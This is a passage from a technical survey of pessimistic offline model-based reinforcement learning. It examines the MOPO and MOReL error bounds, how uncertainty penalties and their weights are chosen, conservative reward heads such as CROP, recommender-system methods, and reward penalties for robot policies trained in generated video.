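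The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate the return of $\pi$ by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$.

MOPO's policy does nearly as well as any policy whose imagined rollouts stay where the model is accurate. The policy that collected the data should be one of these, since the model learned from the states that policy visits. How close MOPO's policy comes to the best policy overall depends on how well the data cover the states the best policy would visit.

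The second inequality in the chain requires a policy that maximises $\tilde J$. The implementation searches for this policy with soft actor-critic, which trains its own value head by bootstrapping. The theorem doesn't cover errors in that value head.

### How large is λ in theory?

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. Then $c = 100$ and $\lambda = 99$, so a total variation error of 0.01 incurs a penalty of 0.99 per step, almost the maximum reward for a step. If $u$ equals 0.01 everywhere, $\epsilon_u$ is 1 and the allowance $2\lambda\epsilon_u$ is 198. No return can exceed 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To guarantee a return within 10 of a comparison policy's, the error along that policy's rollouts has to average about 0.0005 or less.

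The weight also depends on how one defines total variation. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues equate two definitions that differ by a factor of 2. This makes no difference when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If they lie between −1 and 1, values run from −100 to 100, and moving 1 per cent of the probability from the best state to the worst lowers the expected value by 2. Under the usual definition, the largest difference in the probability of any event, the penalty would then have to be 1.98 per step.

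Total variation has a more serious drawback in the simulated robots on which researchers usually test these agents. Those simulators are deterministic, so the true next state is a single point, while MOPO's model predicts a normal distribution around its best guess. A normal distribution gives any single point a probability of zero, so the total variation distance takes its largest possible value even if the guess is off by a millionth, and the bound is uninformative. The Wasserstein version avoids this problem, but it needs a value for $L_v$, and Yu and colleagues concede that the assumption behind it is generally impossible to verify in their setting. They prefer total variation because its assumption is so mild.

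### Adding the reward error

The reward terms in the telescoping lemma cancel only if both MDPs have the same reward function. If the model predicts rewards, the difference between $\hat r$ and $r$ remains at every step, and a penalty for transition errors may not cover it.

Yu and colleagues' remedy of treating the reward as part of the next state is valid but crude, because it gives the same weight to reward errors and transition errors, which are quite different. Suppose the true reward is 0.51 and a deterministic reward head predicts 0.50. Total variation counts any such mismatch as a complete error, so the penalty is about 99, even though the reward is off by only 0.01 at that step.

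A more direct extension keeps the two errors apart. Let $u_r(s,a)$ be at least $|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)|$ everywhere, and let $u_T$ be an admissible error estimator for the transitions. Writing $r$ as $\hat r - (\hat r - r)$ in the lemma gives

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\hat r - (\hat r - r) - \gamma G\big)\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\hat r - u_r - \lambda u_T\big)\Big]$$

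The penalised reward is therefore

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - u_r(s,a) - \gamma c\, u_T(s,a)$$

The rest of the proof of Theorem 4.4 still holds when $u_r + \lambda u_T$ replaces $\lambda u$. The reward error is weighted by 1 because it changes the return only at the step where it occurs. A transition error can change every later reward, so its weight contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ when the bound uses total variation. In the example of 0.50 and 0.51, the direct extension gives a penalty of 0.01.

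The reward-error bound $u_r$ is still hard to find, because it has to hold at every state an imagined rollout might reach, including states far from the data. An impossible state, like Talvitie's garbled explosion, has no true reward to compare with. The original lemma has the same problem, because it uses the true value of imagined states and so assumes that the environment could in principle start from them. The extension also measures error against the reward that the environment records, so it doesn't cover mistakes in the recorded rewards themselves.

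### The penalty MOPO computes

MOPO's implementation trains seven networks and generates rollouts with the five that predict held-out data best. For each network, it computes the Euclidean norm of the predicted standard deviations of the next state's components and the reward. The penalty is the largest of these norms in the ensemble.

This gives uncertainty about the reward very little influence on the penalty. Suppose a model has 17 state outputs, as in HalfCheetah, and one reward output, and the network with the largest total gives each output a standard deviation of 0.1. The penalty before weighting is $\sqrt{18 \times 0.01} \approx 0.42$. If the reward's standard deviation triples to 0.3 while the others stay at 0.1, the penalty rises only to $\sqrt{0.17 + 0.09} \approx 0.51$. In the direct extension, raising the bound on the reward error by 0.2 would raise the penalty by the full 0.2.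 If instead the standard deviations of the 17 state outputs rise to 0.3 and the reward's stays at 0.1, MOPO's penalty rises to 1.24. The penalty can therefore stay almost the same when the reward prediction becomes much more uncertain, so long as the model remains confident about the motion.

A predicted standard deviation measures how much outcomes vary around the network's guess, which is different from the distance in the proof. A network can make a bad guess with a small standard deviation in a region without data, and no step in the proof converts a standard deviation of 0.42 into a bound on lost return. Yu and colleagues therefore leave $\lambda$ to the user and advise raising it if $u$ tends to understate the true error. On the standard benchmark they chose values from 0.5 to 5, while the bounded-reward version of the theory gives 99 for a reward limit of 1 and a discount of 0.99.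 The two scales aren't directly comparable, because $u$ is in different units.

The penalty can still be useful without a guarantee. MOPO's average return on the HalfCheetah jumping task was about 4,017, and Yu and colleagues also tested other versions on this task. Without a penalty, the average return over six runs was −981, with a standard deviation of 5,625 between runs. A penalty based on ensemble disagreement gave 3,577. A penalty equal to the model's actual error, computed from the simulator, gave 3,819, so using the exact transition error did not improve on MOPO's standard penalty for this task.

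MOPO's penalty helps much less when the agent has less reason to leave its data. On one of the benchmark's HalfCheetah datasets, which mixes good and bad running, average returns were 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it. The penalty made the runs more consistent, with a standard deviation of 35 instead of 429.

Pessimism also doesn't make up for missing data. Yu and colleagues took a log of a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead and rewarded the agent for running at an angle. At 30 degrees, MOPO beat the best logged episode, scoring 2,531 against 2,312. At 45 degrees it averaged 2,571, below the best logged 3,169. At 90 degrees it averaged −503, below the best logged 839 but above the log's mean of −902. This roughly fits the theorem, whose guarantee weakens as the comparison policy moves away from the data.

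### MOReL's line between known and unknown

MOReL classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown, without grading the size of the model's error, and stops any imagined rollout that reaches an unknown pair. In the theory, a detector marks a pair as known only if it can guarantee that the total variation distance between the learned and true transitions is at most $\alpha$. All other pairs count as unknown, even where the model is accurate.

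Such a rollout ends in an absorbing state called HALT, which gives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\kappa = R_{\max}$, nothing in the environment can be worse than HALT.

The proof goes through an intermediate MDP, which has the true transitions for known pairs but still sends unknown pairs to HALT. Halting can only lower the return, so the intermediate return is never above the true one. The learned model differs from this intermediate MDP by at most $\alpha$ per transition, plus any error in the learned distribution of starting states. Let $d_0$ be the total variation distance between the true and learned starting distributions, and let $\tilde J$ now be the return in MOReL's pessimistic MDP. Kidambi and colleagues show that

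$$\tilde J(\pi) \le J(\pi) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,d_0 + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

MOPO's $\tilde J$ is a strict lower bound if $u$ is admissible. MOReL's is only approximate, because it does not penalize the small errors that remain in the known region, and these can add up. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the last term of its bound is 198, and the widest possible gap between two returns is 200. As with MOPO, a model that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step is far too inaccurate for the bound to be useful over such a long horizon.

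A second result limits how far MOReL's policy can fall short of the best policy $\pi^*$. Apart from the planner's own shortfall and doubled versions of the two terms above, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,T_{\mathcal U}}\big]$$

where $T_{\mathcal U}$ is the number of steps before $\pi^*$ first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. With the same numbers, this is about 73 if the best policy reaches unknown territory after 100 steps, but only 1.3 if that happens after 500. Kidambi and colleagues also construct environments in which any offline method must lose almost this much, up to a logarithmic factor. In the worst case, then, the loss comes from the gap in the data, and a bolder algorithm would suffer it too.

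For a learned reward, the detector would also have to guarantee a small reward error at each known pair. An error of at most $\beta$ would add $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ to the first bound. In MOReL's formal definition, an unknown pair still receives its ordinary reward, and the reward of $-\kappa$ starts one step later, in HALT. This is harmless when the reward is known, but with a learned reward head the agent would receive one predicted reward at an unknown pair, where nothing supports the prediction. Giving the unknown pair itself a reward of $-\kappa$ would fix this, and the accompanying text describes the method that way.

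In practice no detector can guarantee $\alpha$, so MOReL compares the ensemble's disagreement about the next state with a threshold. This test does not use the reward. In the experiments, the researchers added the robot's centre-of-mass velocity to the state so that they could calculate the reward from it. They set the reward in HALT to the lowest reward in the dataset, shifted by 30, 50, 100 or 200, whichever worked best.

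As the theory suggests, MOReL's pessimistic return followed the true return during training and never exceeded it by much. An agent that planned in the learned model without safeguards often did well at first, but on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d its performance could collapse after a few hundred updates.

### A hard cut-off and a soft penalty

Yu and colleagues mention one advantage of a soft penalty, which is that a policy may take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. Suppose a runner has to take three poorly predicted steps to reach a faster gait, which then earns 1 extra reward per step for 100 steps. With $u = 0.1$ at each of the three steps and $\lambda = 5$, the soft penalties total 1.5, and the agent accepts them. If the first of those steps exceeds MOReL's threshold, the imagined rollout ends there and the agent never learns about the gait.

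A soft penalty like MOPO's can be too small to offset a large reward error. If a reward head overstates the reward of an unfamiliar state by 50, a penalty of 0.5 will hardly deter the agent. MOReL's penalty $\kappa$ would deter it if $\kappa$ were large enough and the networks disagreed enough to trigger the detector. Below the detector's threshold, MOReL applies no penalty, so its policy can still accumulate many small errors.

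*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2022) found that the model's error grew steadily with time when averaged over many imagined rollouts. Within a single rollout, the error came in spikes, and the predictions often became accurate again afterwards. A rule that ends the rollout at the first spike therefore loses the good steps that would follow. The paper suggests a hybrid that penalises uncertain transitions but lets the rollout continue.

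The early benchmark scores seem to favour the hard cut-off. D4RL is a collection of datasets for offline learning, with scores scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table gives some of the original results, and those of a MOPO-style agent whose settings Lu and colleagues tuned for each dataset.

| D4RL dataset | MOPO | MOReL | MOPO, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 53.1 | 40.2 | 58.0 |
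| Hopper, medium | 28.0 | 95.4 | 69.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 23.7 | 108.7 | 105.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 17.8 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 36.7 | 64.4 | 65.2 |

These numbers are a weak comparison of the two designs. Lu and colleagues point out that the MOReL scores come from a later version of the datasets, with better data. They also closed the gap in average score while keeping a soft penalty, by changing the uncertainty estimate, its weight, the rollout length and the number of networks. These settings evidently mattered at least as much as the choice between a cut-off and a penalty.

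### Do the estimates track the true error?

Lu and colleagues tested six uncertainty estimates, including MOPO's and MOReL's, in two ways. First, they trained models on one dataset and measured their errors on another from the same environment. The second test was closer to what an optimiser does. They trained policies in the model without a penalty and selected the five whose imagined returns most exceeded their real ones. They then loaded each imagined state into the simulator, took the same action and compared the true next state with the predicted one. The simulator could load almost any state the model produced, so the lemma's assumption about imagined states was rarely a problem, at least in this test.

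In the first test on HalfCheetah, MOPO's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the true error, and MOReL's had 0.79. Under exploitation both fell to 0.58, so on this task the estimates became less informative in the situation they are meant for. Hopper showed no such drop, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.75 under exploitation. The standard deviation of the whole ensemble, which combines the networks' disagreement with their predicted noise, did slightly better than either estimate in all these comparisons. Two more elaborate estimates had correlations close to zero in several of the tests.

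A correlation of 0.8 is useful to an optimiser, but it doesn't make an estimator admissible. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the errors, so an estimate that is a hundred times too small can still correlate perfectly. It also averages over many steps, while the proof needs the bound to hold at every step.

The researchers also checked how well the estimates pick out the spikes. For the largest 10 per cent of errors, a randomly chosen spike had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen ordinary step about 90 per cent of the time. False alarms were common when the target was the largest 1 per cent of errors. Average precision, the share of alarms that are correct averaged over possible thresholds, was then 0.20 for MOPO's estimate and 0.26 for MOReL's. A hard cut-off aimed at the worst errors would therefore end many rollouts that were going well.

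The estimates were better at detecting wrong predictions than at detecting distance from the data. In the same test with the top 10 per cent, the figure for the better estimates fell from roughly 90 per cent to between 76 and 79 per cent when the target was distance from the nearest recorded step. This is partly welcome, since a model can predict correctly in unfamiliar places and the agent should be free to go there. But a low penalty therefore isn't a sign that the data support a prediction.

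All of these measurements compare predicted and true next states, so they are evidence about $u_T$ but don't show how well an ensemble would estimate $u_r$.

### How researchers choose λ

If an estimate ranks errors roughly correctly but has an arbitrary scale, $\lambda$ has to set the scale. Yu and colleagues mostly tried $\lambda$ values of 1 and 5, with rollouts of 1 or 5 steps, and reported the combination with the best final performance. Kidambi and colleagues also used rollouts in the real environment to help choose MOReL's settings. Both teams trained their policies only on the fixed data, but they chose settings using feedback that a truly offline user wouldn't have.

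No single $\lambda$ seems to work everywhere. When Lu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each dataset, the best $\lambda$ for one estimate, the ensemble's standard deviation, ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. The best rollouts were often much longer than MOPO's, at up to 47 steps. An estimate that takes the largest value in an ensemble can also grow as networks are added, so a $\lambda$ chosen for five networks may be too high for ten.

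One way around this is to adjust $\lambda$ automatically during training so that the penalty meets a fixed constraint. Lu and colleagues did this with the same constraint and 20-step rollouts for all 12 datasets. The average score was 49.0, 43 per cent above their own run of MOPO but well below the 65.2 from separate tuning.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, found that policies failed when the penalty weight $\lambda$ was either too low or too high. They trained ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, to walk at a commanded speed. Their world model has one shared recurrent network with five prediction heads, and the penalty is the variance of the heads' predicted observations. At $\lambda = 0.5$ or below, the policy exploited the model, earning high rewards in imagination but failing when tested, with the robot colliding or unable to walk. At 1.0 the robot walked well.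 At 2.0 or above, it stood still or barely moved. The two failing values, 0.5 and 2.0, differ by a factor of four, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weight may need tuning for each task.

The reward in this study is a fixed formula with ten terms, such as how closely the robot follows the commanded speed and how much torque it applies. The agent doesn't have to learn the formula, but the inputs to it are predicted. Two terms depend on contact, one counting unwanted knee contacts and the other rewarding time with the feet in the air. The world model predicts contacts alongside the observation, but the penalty as defined includes only the variance of the observation. A wrong contact prediction could therefore produce a wrong reward without raising the penalty.

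Li and colleagues also trained a policy on data from the physical robot and ran it on the hardware. They describe this as a first for a walking policy learned by a model-based method from offline data alone. The result shows that a penalty without a guarantee can work well enough on a real robot, at least when its weight is well chosen.

In September 2026, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz independently repeated the experiment in simulation with different values of $\lambda$, in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, a paper mainly about training the world model more efficiently. Without a penalty, the policy had a higher imagined return and visited more uncertain states. As $\lambda$ rose, the gap between imagined and simulated return shrank, as in the original study.

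A smaller gap doesn't by itself mean a better policy. A model may predict very accurately that a robot standing still will earn a low return. Zymla and colleagues found that a stronger penalty also reduced the reward the policy earned in imagination. Their experiment supports the claim that the penalty limits exploitation, but they didn't test the policies on hardware.

Zymla and colleagues also had to rebuild much of the method, because the original researchers had released neither the dataset nor the code for offline training. The released world model predicted their ANYmal data no better than a constant guess of the average state. They checked that this wasn't due to a mistake in how they had connected the model, and concluded that it doesn't transfer to their data. A world model that is good enough for one dataset can evidently be useless on another from the same type of robot, so we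 can't assume that its error estimates, or a value of $\lambda$ tuned to them, will carry over.

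## How can the reward head itself be made pessimistic?

MOPO's combined penalty hardly changes when only the reward prediction becomes uncertain. A designer who distrusts the reward head can penalise it separately, using an estimate of its prediction error. The most direct way to estimate this error is to train several reward heads and measure how much they disagree.

### Several reward heads

For example, five reward heads can learn from the same data, starting from different random weights, and the agent can score each plan by the mean of their predictions minus one standard deviation.

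| Plan | Five predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 2, 8, 3, 8 | 6 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| B | 5, 5, 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

If only A and B are available, an agent that ranks options by their mean picks A. The penalised agent picks B, as it would with any penalty above about 0.44 standard deviations.

A further plan, C, is truly worth 0, but all five heads mistakenly score it 7. Because the heads agree, the penalty doesn't lower C's score, and the agent picks C with or without the penalty. The penalty even increases C's lead over the next-best plan from 1 to 2.6, because it lowers the scores of the alternatives.

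If the data contain nothing like C and the most similar recorded plans all earned 7, every head may extrapolate to 7. The heads may also all predict 7 because the recorded rewards are wrong.

Adding heads doesn't remove a shared error. Suppose each head's error has a standard deviation of 3 and any two heads' errors have a correlation of 0.9. With 100 heads, the spread of their predictions is about 0.95, but their average is still typically off by about 2.8. The designer could triple the weight on the spread to make up for this, but would need to compare the predictions with the true rewards to know that the correlation was 0.9.

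The example scores whole plans, whereas a reward head predicts one step at a time. Suppose one head predicts rewards of 3 and then 5, and another predicts 5 and then 3. Both predict a total of 8, but their predictions for each step have a standard deviation of 1, so the step penalties add up to 2. Without discounting, the sum of the step penalties is never smaller than a penalty on the total, so an agent that penalises each step is more cautious than necessary when errors cancel.

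### One head that predicts a distribution

A cheaper option seems to be a single *distributional* reward head, which predicts a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In the simplest version the head outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training minimises

$$\log\sigma + \frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

over the recorded rewards $r$. If an action has paid 0 and 10 equally often, the best fit is $\mu = 5$ and $\sigma = 5$, and it stays there however many more trials the data include. The predicted spread is therefore aleatoric uncertainty.

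The predicted $\sigma$ can also be smallest where epistemic uncertainty is large. If the data contain a single trial of an action, with a reward of 7, the loss keeps falling as $\mu$ approaches 7 and $\sigma$ approaches 0. A flexible enough network may therefore predict a $\sigma$ near 0 for an action that was tried only once.

Several distributional heads can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The variance of their combined prediction is

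$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $M$ is the number of heads and $\bar\mu$ is the average of their means. A penalty for missing data should use only the second term, which would still be zero for plan C.

### CROP: low rewards for random actions

An ensemble can't lower a prediction unless its members disagree. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *CROP*, avoid this requirement by training the reward head to predict low rewards for actions that the data rarely contain. CROP (Conservative Reward for model-based Offline Policy optimization) draws ten random actions $\bar a$ in each recorded state and minimises

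$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(\hat r(s,a)-R(s,a)\big)^2 + \beta\,\operatorname{mean}\,\hat r(s,\bar a)\Big]$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the recorded reward. The first term fits the data, and the second pushes down the predicted reward of every action. For common actions the first term pushes back, but for rare ones there is little to resist the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat r(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{\mu}{\bar\pi(a|s)}$$

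Here $\mu$ is the density of the uniform distribution over actions, and $\bar\pi(a|s)$ is the density of action $a$ given state $s$ in the data. The paper writes $\beta$ where the derivative gives $\beta/2$, but this makes no practical difference because the researchers tune $\beta$.

With $\beta = 0.05$, the formula subtracts 0.025 from the reward of an action that occurs as often as it would under random choice, and 2.5 from the reward of one that is a hundred times rarer. It gives minus infinity for an action that never occurs. In practice, some predictions fell toward minus infinity and made training unstable, so Li and colleagues restrict the head's output to the range between the lowest and highest rewards in the data.

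CROP can lower the score of plan C, even though the five heads agree, if C depends on rare actions, but not if C consists of common actions with wrong recorded rewards. The loss also covers only recorded states, so it does not determine which actions should receive a low reward when an imagined rollout reaches a state outside the data. CROP limits this problem by starting its rollouts from recorded states and stopping them after 5 or 10 steps.

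The theory compares the learned value $\hat Q^\pi$ of an action with its true value $Q^\pi$:

$$\hat Q^\pi \;\le\; Q^\pi - \beta\, S^\pi\!\left[\frac{\mu}{\bar\pi}\right] + S^\pi[\phi]$$

The operator $S^\pi$ adds up a quantity along the policy's future path, with the usual discounting. The allowance for errors at each step is

$$\phi = \frac{C_r + 2\gamma C_T R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)}{\sqrt{|D(s,a)|}} + \epsilon_r + \frac{2 f\gamma\,\epsilon_T R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

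The first part is sampling error, which has constants $C_r$ for the reward and $C_T$ for the transitions and shrinks as the number of records $|D(s,a)|$ grows. The other two parts come from imperfect fitting of the reward head ($\epsilon_r$) and the transition model ($\epsilon_T$), and $f$ is the share of imagined data in training. If $\beta$ is large enough, the penalty exceeds $\phi$ and the agent cannot overestimate the value. The penalty exceeds $\phi$ most easily for rare actions, because it grows with the inverse of an action's frequency, while the sampling error grows only with the inverse square root of that frequency.

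The values of $\beta$ that work in practice are much too small for this guarantee. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, CROP's setting of $f = 0.5$, and fitting errors $\epsilon_r = \epsilon_T = 0.01$, $\phi$ is about 1 per step even without sampling error. For a policy that acts like the one in the data, the ratio $\mu/\bar\pi$ averages at most 1, so the penalty averages no more than $\beta$ per step. The largest $\beta$ in the D4RL experiments was 0.05, a twentieth of what the bound would require.

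Under a second bound, the chosen policy performs at least as well as the data-collecting policy, plus the chosen policy's predicted advantage, minus an allowance $\delta$. With the same numbers, the reward head's fitting error adds 2 to $\delta$ and the transition model's adds 99. CROP makes only the reward head pessimistic, so the transition model's larger error remains.

Li and colleagues also state that, for large $\beta$, CROP underestimates rare actions more than common ones. This is true of the immediate reward, but for long-run values the proof would need a further condition, because a common action can lead to states where the policy takes rare actions.

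On D4RL, CROP averaged 78.6 over 12 datasets. Count-MORL, which uses a separate counter to penalise rare state-action pairs, scored 78.8, and PMDB, the best method in the comparison, scored 79.9. COMBO, which lowers values instead of rewards, scored 68.9. RAMBO, which adversarially retrains the whole world model during policy training, scored 65.7. The other methods' scores come from their own papers, so small differences mean little, but CROP is clearly competitive for such a simple change to the loss.

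It is less clear how much the random-action term contributes to the score. Averaging the ensemble's reward predictions, instead of using a randomly chosen member's, raised the score only from 77.2 to 78.6, and Li and colleagues conclude that the conservative reward is mainly responsible for the performance. However, none of their ablations on D4RL sets $\beta$ to zero while keeping the limits on the head's output. Those limits alone prevent the head from predicting a reward above the best one in the data, which rules out the most extreme overestimates.

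CROP's main drawback is that it needs tuning. Li and colleagues chose $\beta$ from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 and the rollout length from 5 and 10, separately for each dataset, and they list choosing these values without online evaluation as future work. The agent also avoids good actions that happen to be rare, even when the reward head would have predicted their rewards correctly. As $\beta$ grows, the policy gets closer to simply imitating the most common action. Training on the three "medium" datasets took about 27 hours on average, compared with 36 hours for RAMBO.

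### Recommender systems

In a recommender system, an action shows the user an item, and the reward is the user's feedback, such as a rating or the share of a video watched. The world model is mainly a reward predictor, which fills in the missing entries in a table of users and items. The data contain about 16 per cent of the entries for the short-video dataset KuaiRec and 0.7 per cent for KuaiRand. A separate *state tracker* updates the user's recent history with each new item and its predicted reward, so a reward error can also affect the next state.

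ROLeR and DARLR, two methods from the same research group, build on DORL. DORL averages the reward predictions of several models and subtracts the largest variance that any of them predicts. That variance is the spread of a distributional head, so it mostly measures noise in the feedback. DORL also adds a bonus that encourages varied recommendations.

The table shows the average total reward per session of up to 30 recommendations. The Coat dataset contains shopping ratings, and the Yahoo dataset contains music ratings. MBPO is a model-based agent with no penalty, and the last row shows an agent that trains on the reward function used for testing.

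| Method | KuaiRec | KuaiRand | Coat | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO | 12.0 | 10.9 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| MOPO | 11.4 | 10.9 | 71.2 | 65.5 |
| DORL | 20.5 | 11.9 | 71.4 | 66.4 |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 13.5 | 76.2 | 68.4 |
| DARLR | 35.2 | 13.8 | 78.0 | 68.5 |
| Test reward | 36.7 | 14.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 |

On KuaiRec, MOPO's ensemble penalty made almost no difference to total reward. It raised the average reward per recommendation from 0.77 to 0.89 but shortened the average session from 15.6 recommendations to 12.8. The simulated user leaves when categories repeat within a few recommendations, and MOPO's choices were more concentrated in popular categories. Pessimism about individual rewards can therefore reduce the total reward over a session.

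Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *ROLeR*, replace the predicted reward with the average feedback of the $k$ most similar users in the training data, $\tilde r$. The penalty $\tilde P_U$ is the average distance from the user to those neighbours, and the agent trains on

$$r = \tilde r\,(1-\tilde P_U) + \lambda_E P_E$$

where $\lambda_E P_E$ is DORL's diversity bonus. If three neighbours rated an item 3, 4 and 5, the estimate is 4. With an average distance of 0.2, the agent counts it as 3.2.

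In this formula the penalty depends on the user but not the item. It scales all of a user's item rewards by the same factor, so it can't steer the agent from an item with an uncertain estimate to one with a safer estimate. It can still change how much the diversity bonus counts and how much each user contributes to training. Zhang and colleagues also describe the method as a weighted average in which closer neighbours count for more, and that version could change the ranking of items.

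The ablation supports the new reward estimate more clearly than the new penalty. On Yahoo, the new penalty with the old reward scored 66.2, slightly below DORL. The new reward with the old penalty scored 68.0, and the full method scored 68.4. On Coat, either change alone scored 72.6, and both together scored 76.2. The standard deviations are around 2, so only the larger differences are informative.

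How the penalty is applied to the reward also matters. On KuaiRand, subtracting the average distance instead of multiplying gave 10.7, less than DORL's 11.9. On KuaiRec, a subtractive version did best and appears to be the source of the headline score of 33.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that neighbour distances are more reliable there because the data cover more of the table.

DARLR keeps revising the reward estimates while the policy trains. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *DARLR*, add a second agent, the selector, which picks reference users at every recommendation. The new estimate $\hat r$ is the average of the rewards that the world model predicts for those users. The penalty is

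$$P_U' = \frac{|\hat r-\hat r_{-1}|}{r_s+r_d}$$

where $\hat r_{-1}$ is the previous estimate, $r_s$ measures how similar the reference users are to the current user, and $r_d$ how different they are from each other. If the estimate moves from 3 to 4 and $r_s + r_d = 1$, the penalty is 1 before weighting. If $r_s + r_d$ is only 0.5, it is 2.

This penalty measures how much an estimate has changed, and an estimate can stop changing while it is still wrong. If the world model overrates an item for every reference user, the average across those users is also too high. Once that average stops changing, the penalty is zero, as it was for plan C.

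In the ablation, the new penalty with ROLeR's fixed reward scored 32.5 on KuaiRec, and the new reward with ROLeR's penalty scored 32.9. Both scores were slightly below ROLeR's, while combining the new reward and penalty raised the score to 35.2. The pattern was the same on KuaiRand and Yahoo. Zhang and colleagues also found that DARLR's reward estimates stayed closer to the true rewards during training than those of DORL and ROLeR on the two datasets they checked. The penalty therefore seems useful with a reward estimate that keeps changing, but there is no sign that it helps alone.

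In the full method, the selector's reward is the predicted recommendation reward plus bonuses for similarity and diversity. Removing both bonuses lowered the KuaiRec score from 35.2 to 13.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the selector's inability to judge which reference users are suitable. Without the bonuses, the selector could probably raise its reward by choosing users who were predicted to like the item, whether or not they resembled the current user. It would then be exploiting the reward estimate it was meant to correct.

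The test on KuaiRec is the most convincing, because its test data contain almost every user's feedback on every item. For the other three datasets, the "true" reward comes from a DeepFM model fitted to test data. The world models are also DeepFM models, so they may share errors with the reward used to evaluate them.

### Robot policies trained in imagined video

In 2026, several groups trained robot policies inside world models that generate video. The policy is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The world model generates the frames that should follow those movements, and a separate reward model estimates from the frames whether the robot has succeeded. The reward can be wrong because the video is wrong, which is a dynamics error often called a *hallucination*, or because the reward model scores an accurate video incorrectly.

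WoVR, an earlier 2026 method, limits how much training relies on long imagined sequences. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two safeguards in WoVR. WoVR starts imagined rollouts from keyframes, which limits the build-up of errors before the outcome. It also updates the world model along with the policy, so that the model keeps up as the robot's behaviour changes. Both safeguards address dynamics errors and don't change the reward model's judgements.

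Chen and colleagues tested a version of WoVR without the second safeguard on three groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. On average, the starting policy succeeded in 48.7 per cent of trials and this version of WoVR in 60.9 per cent. WMPO, another method that trains in imagined video, succeeded in 56.8 per cent. The full WoVR might do better.

HaWMPO adds a hallucination score to this set-up. A network receives eight generated frames, the robot's actions and two reference images, and outputs a score between 0 for reliable and 1 for unreliable. Its training targets come from running the world model on recorded actions and comparing the result with the real video. The comparison covers visual features, depth and motion, and a fourth measure adds image quality. With $H$ as the average score, the reward becomes

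$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R$$

At the main setting of $\alpha = 0.3$, a success with $H = 0.5$ keeps 85 per cent of its reward and a completely hallucinated success keeps 70 per cent, while an accurately imagined failure gets nothing. The policy therefore still learns from hallucinated successes, though somewhat less. HaWMPO also standardises rewards within each group of rollouts, so the reduction cancels out if all successes in a group have the same score.

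The score seems to detect hallucinated clips well. On 50 clips that people had labelled, a randomly chosen hallucinated clip scored higher than a randomly chosen accurate one about 94 per cent of the time. For image quality alone, the figure was 31 per cent, which is worse than chance, so a sharp picture is evidently no sign that the robot's movements would have had the effect shown.

The effect on the policy was mixed. With the score, success rose from 69.2 to 77.2 per cent on the Spatial tasks and from 49.6 to 52.2 on the Object tasks, but fell from 64.0 to 61.6 on the Goal tasks. The average rose by 2.8 points, to 63.7. Success on Goal reached 66.2 per cent with $\alpha = 1$, which suggests that $\alpha = 0.3$ was too weak there. The best $\alpha$ varies between groups of tasks, much as the best $\lambda$ varies between datasets.

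Chen and colleagues also tested a physical robot on two tasks, with 20 trials per task. HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of the 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the starting policy in 27. The three-trial difference between HaWMPO and WoVR is too small to show that either is better.

VLAW adjusts the reward model instead. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, ask a vision-language model whether the video $\tau$ shows the instruction $I$ successfully completed, and count it as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold:

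$$R(\tau) = \mathbf 1\big[P(\text{yes}\mid\tau, I) > \alpha\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how strict the judgement is. The policy then learns by imitating the trajectories that pass, including any wrongly judged successful.

A stricter threshold can improve these examples. Suppose 100 of 1,000 imagined trajectories are real successes. A lenient judge accepts 90 of them along with 90 failures, so half of the training examples are bad. A stricter one accepts 70 successes and 18 failures, which reduces the bad share to about 20 per cent. Losing 20 successes matters little, because the world model can generate more. But even a strict threshold lets through failures to which the judge assigns a probability of success near 1, and it may well do so when a video wrongly shows a success.

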